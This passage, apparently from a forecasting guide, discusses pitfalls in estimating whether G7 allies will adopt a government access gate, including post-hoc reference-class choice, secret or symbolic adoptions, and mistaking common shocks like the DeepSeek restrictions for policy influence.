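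Forecasters may also be tempted to choose a reference class after seeing the answer. The classes compared earlier gave anything from 4% to 91% for the G7 question, so a forecaster can find past cases to support almost any belief. Two warning signs are a class that changes between entries without explanation and a class that gives exactly the probability the forecaster already held. The 6% estimate is open to the same problem, because the Huawei rate was halved as a matter of judgment after six months in which no ally had clearly adopted a gate, and those same months were then used to lower the estimate again. Writing down the class and two alternatives before doing any arithmetic limits this problem.

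A count based on public announcements will miss secret adoptions and include symbolic ones, where a gate exists but nobody applies it. Conner noted that outsiders still knew little about the American framework in October, so they may well miss an ally's agreement with Washington. It helps to record one probability for adoption and another for provable adoption (about 7% and 6% for the G7 question), and to ask separately whether the authority has ever refused anyone access.

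The last error is to mistake a common shock for one government influencing another. Taiwan, Australia and Canada restricted DeepSeek within about ten days of one another, but all three were reacting to the app's sudden popularity, and most of the G7 did not follow. A forecaster who makes this error raises the estimate twice for one event, first when the incident happens and again when a government responds to it. Once the forecast accounts for the incident, another government's response should raise the estimate only if there is evidence that an earlier gate influenced it, such as borrowed wording or an official who cites that gate.
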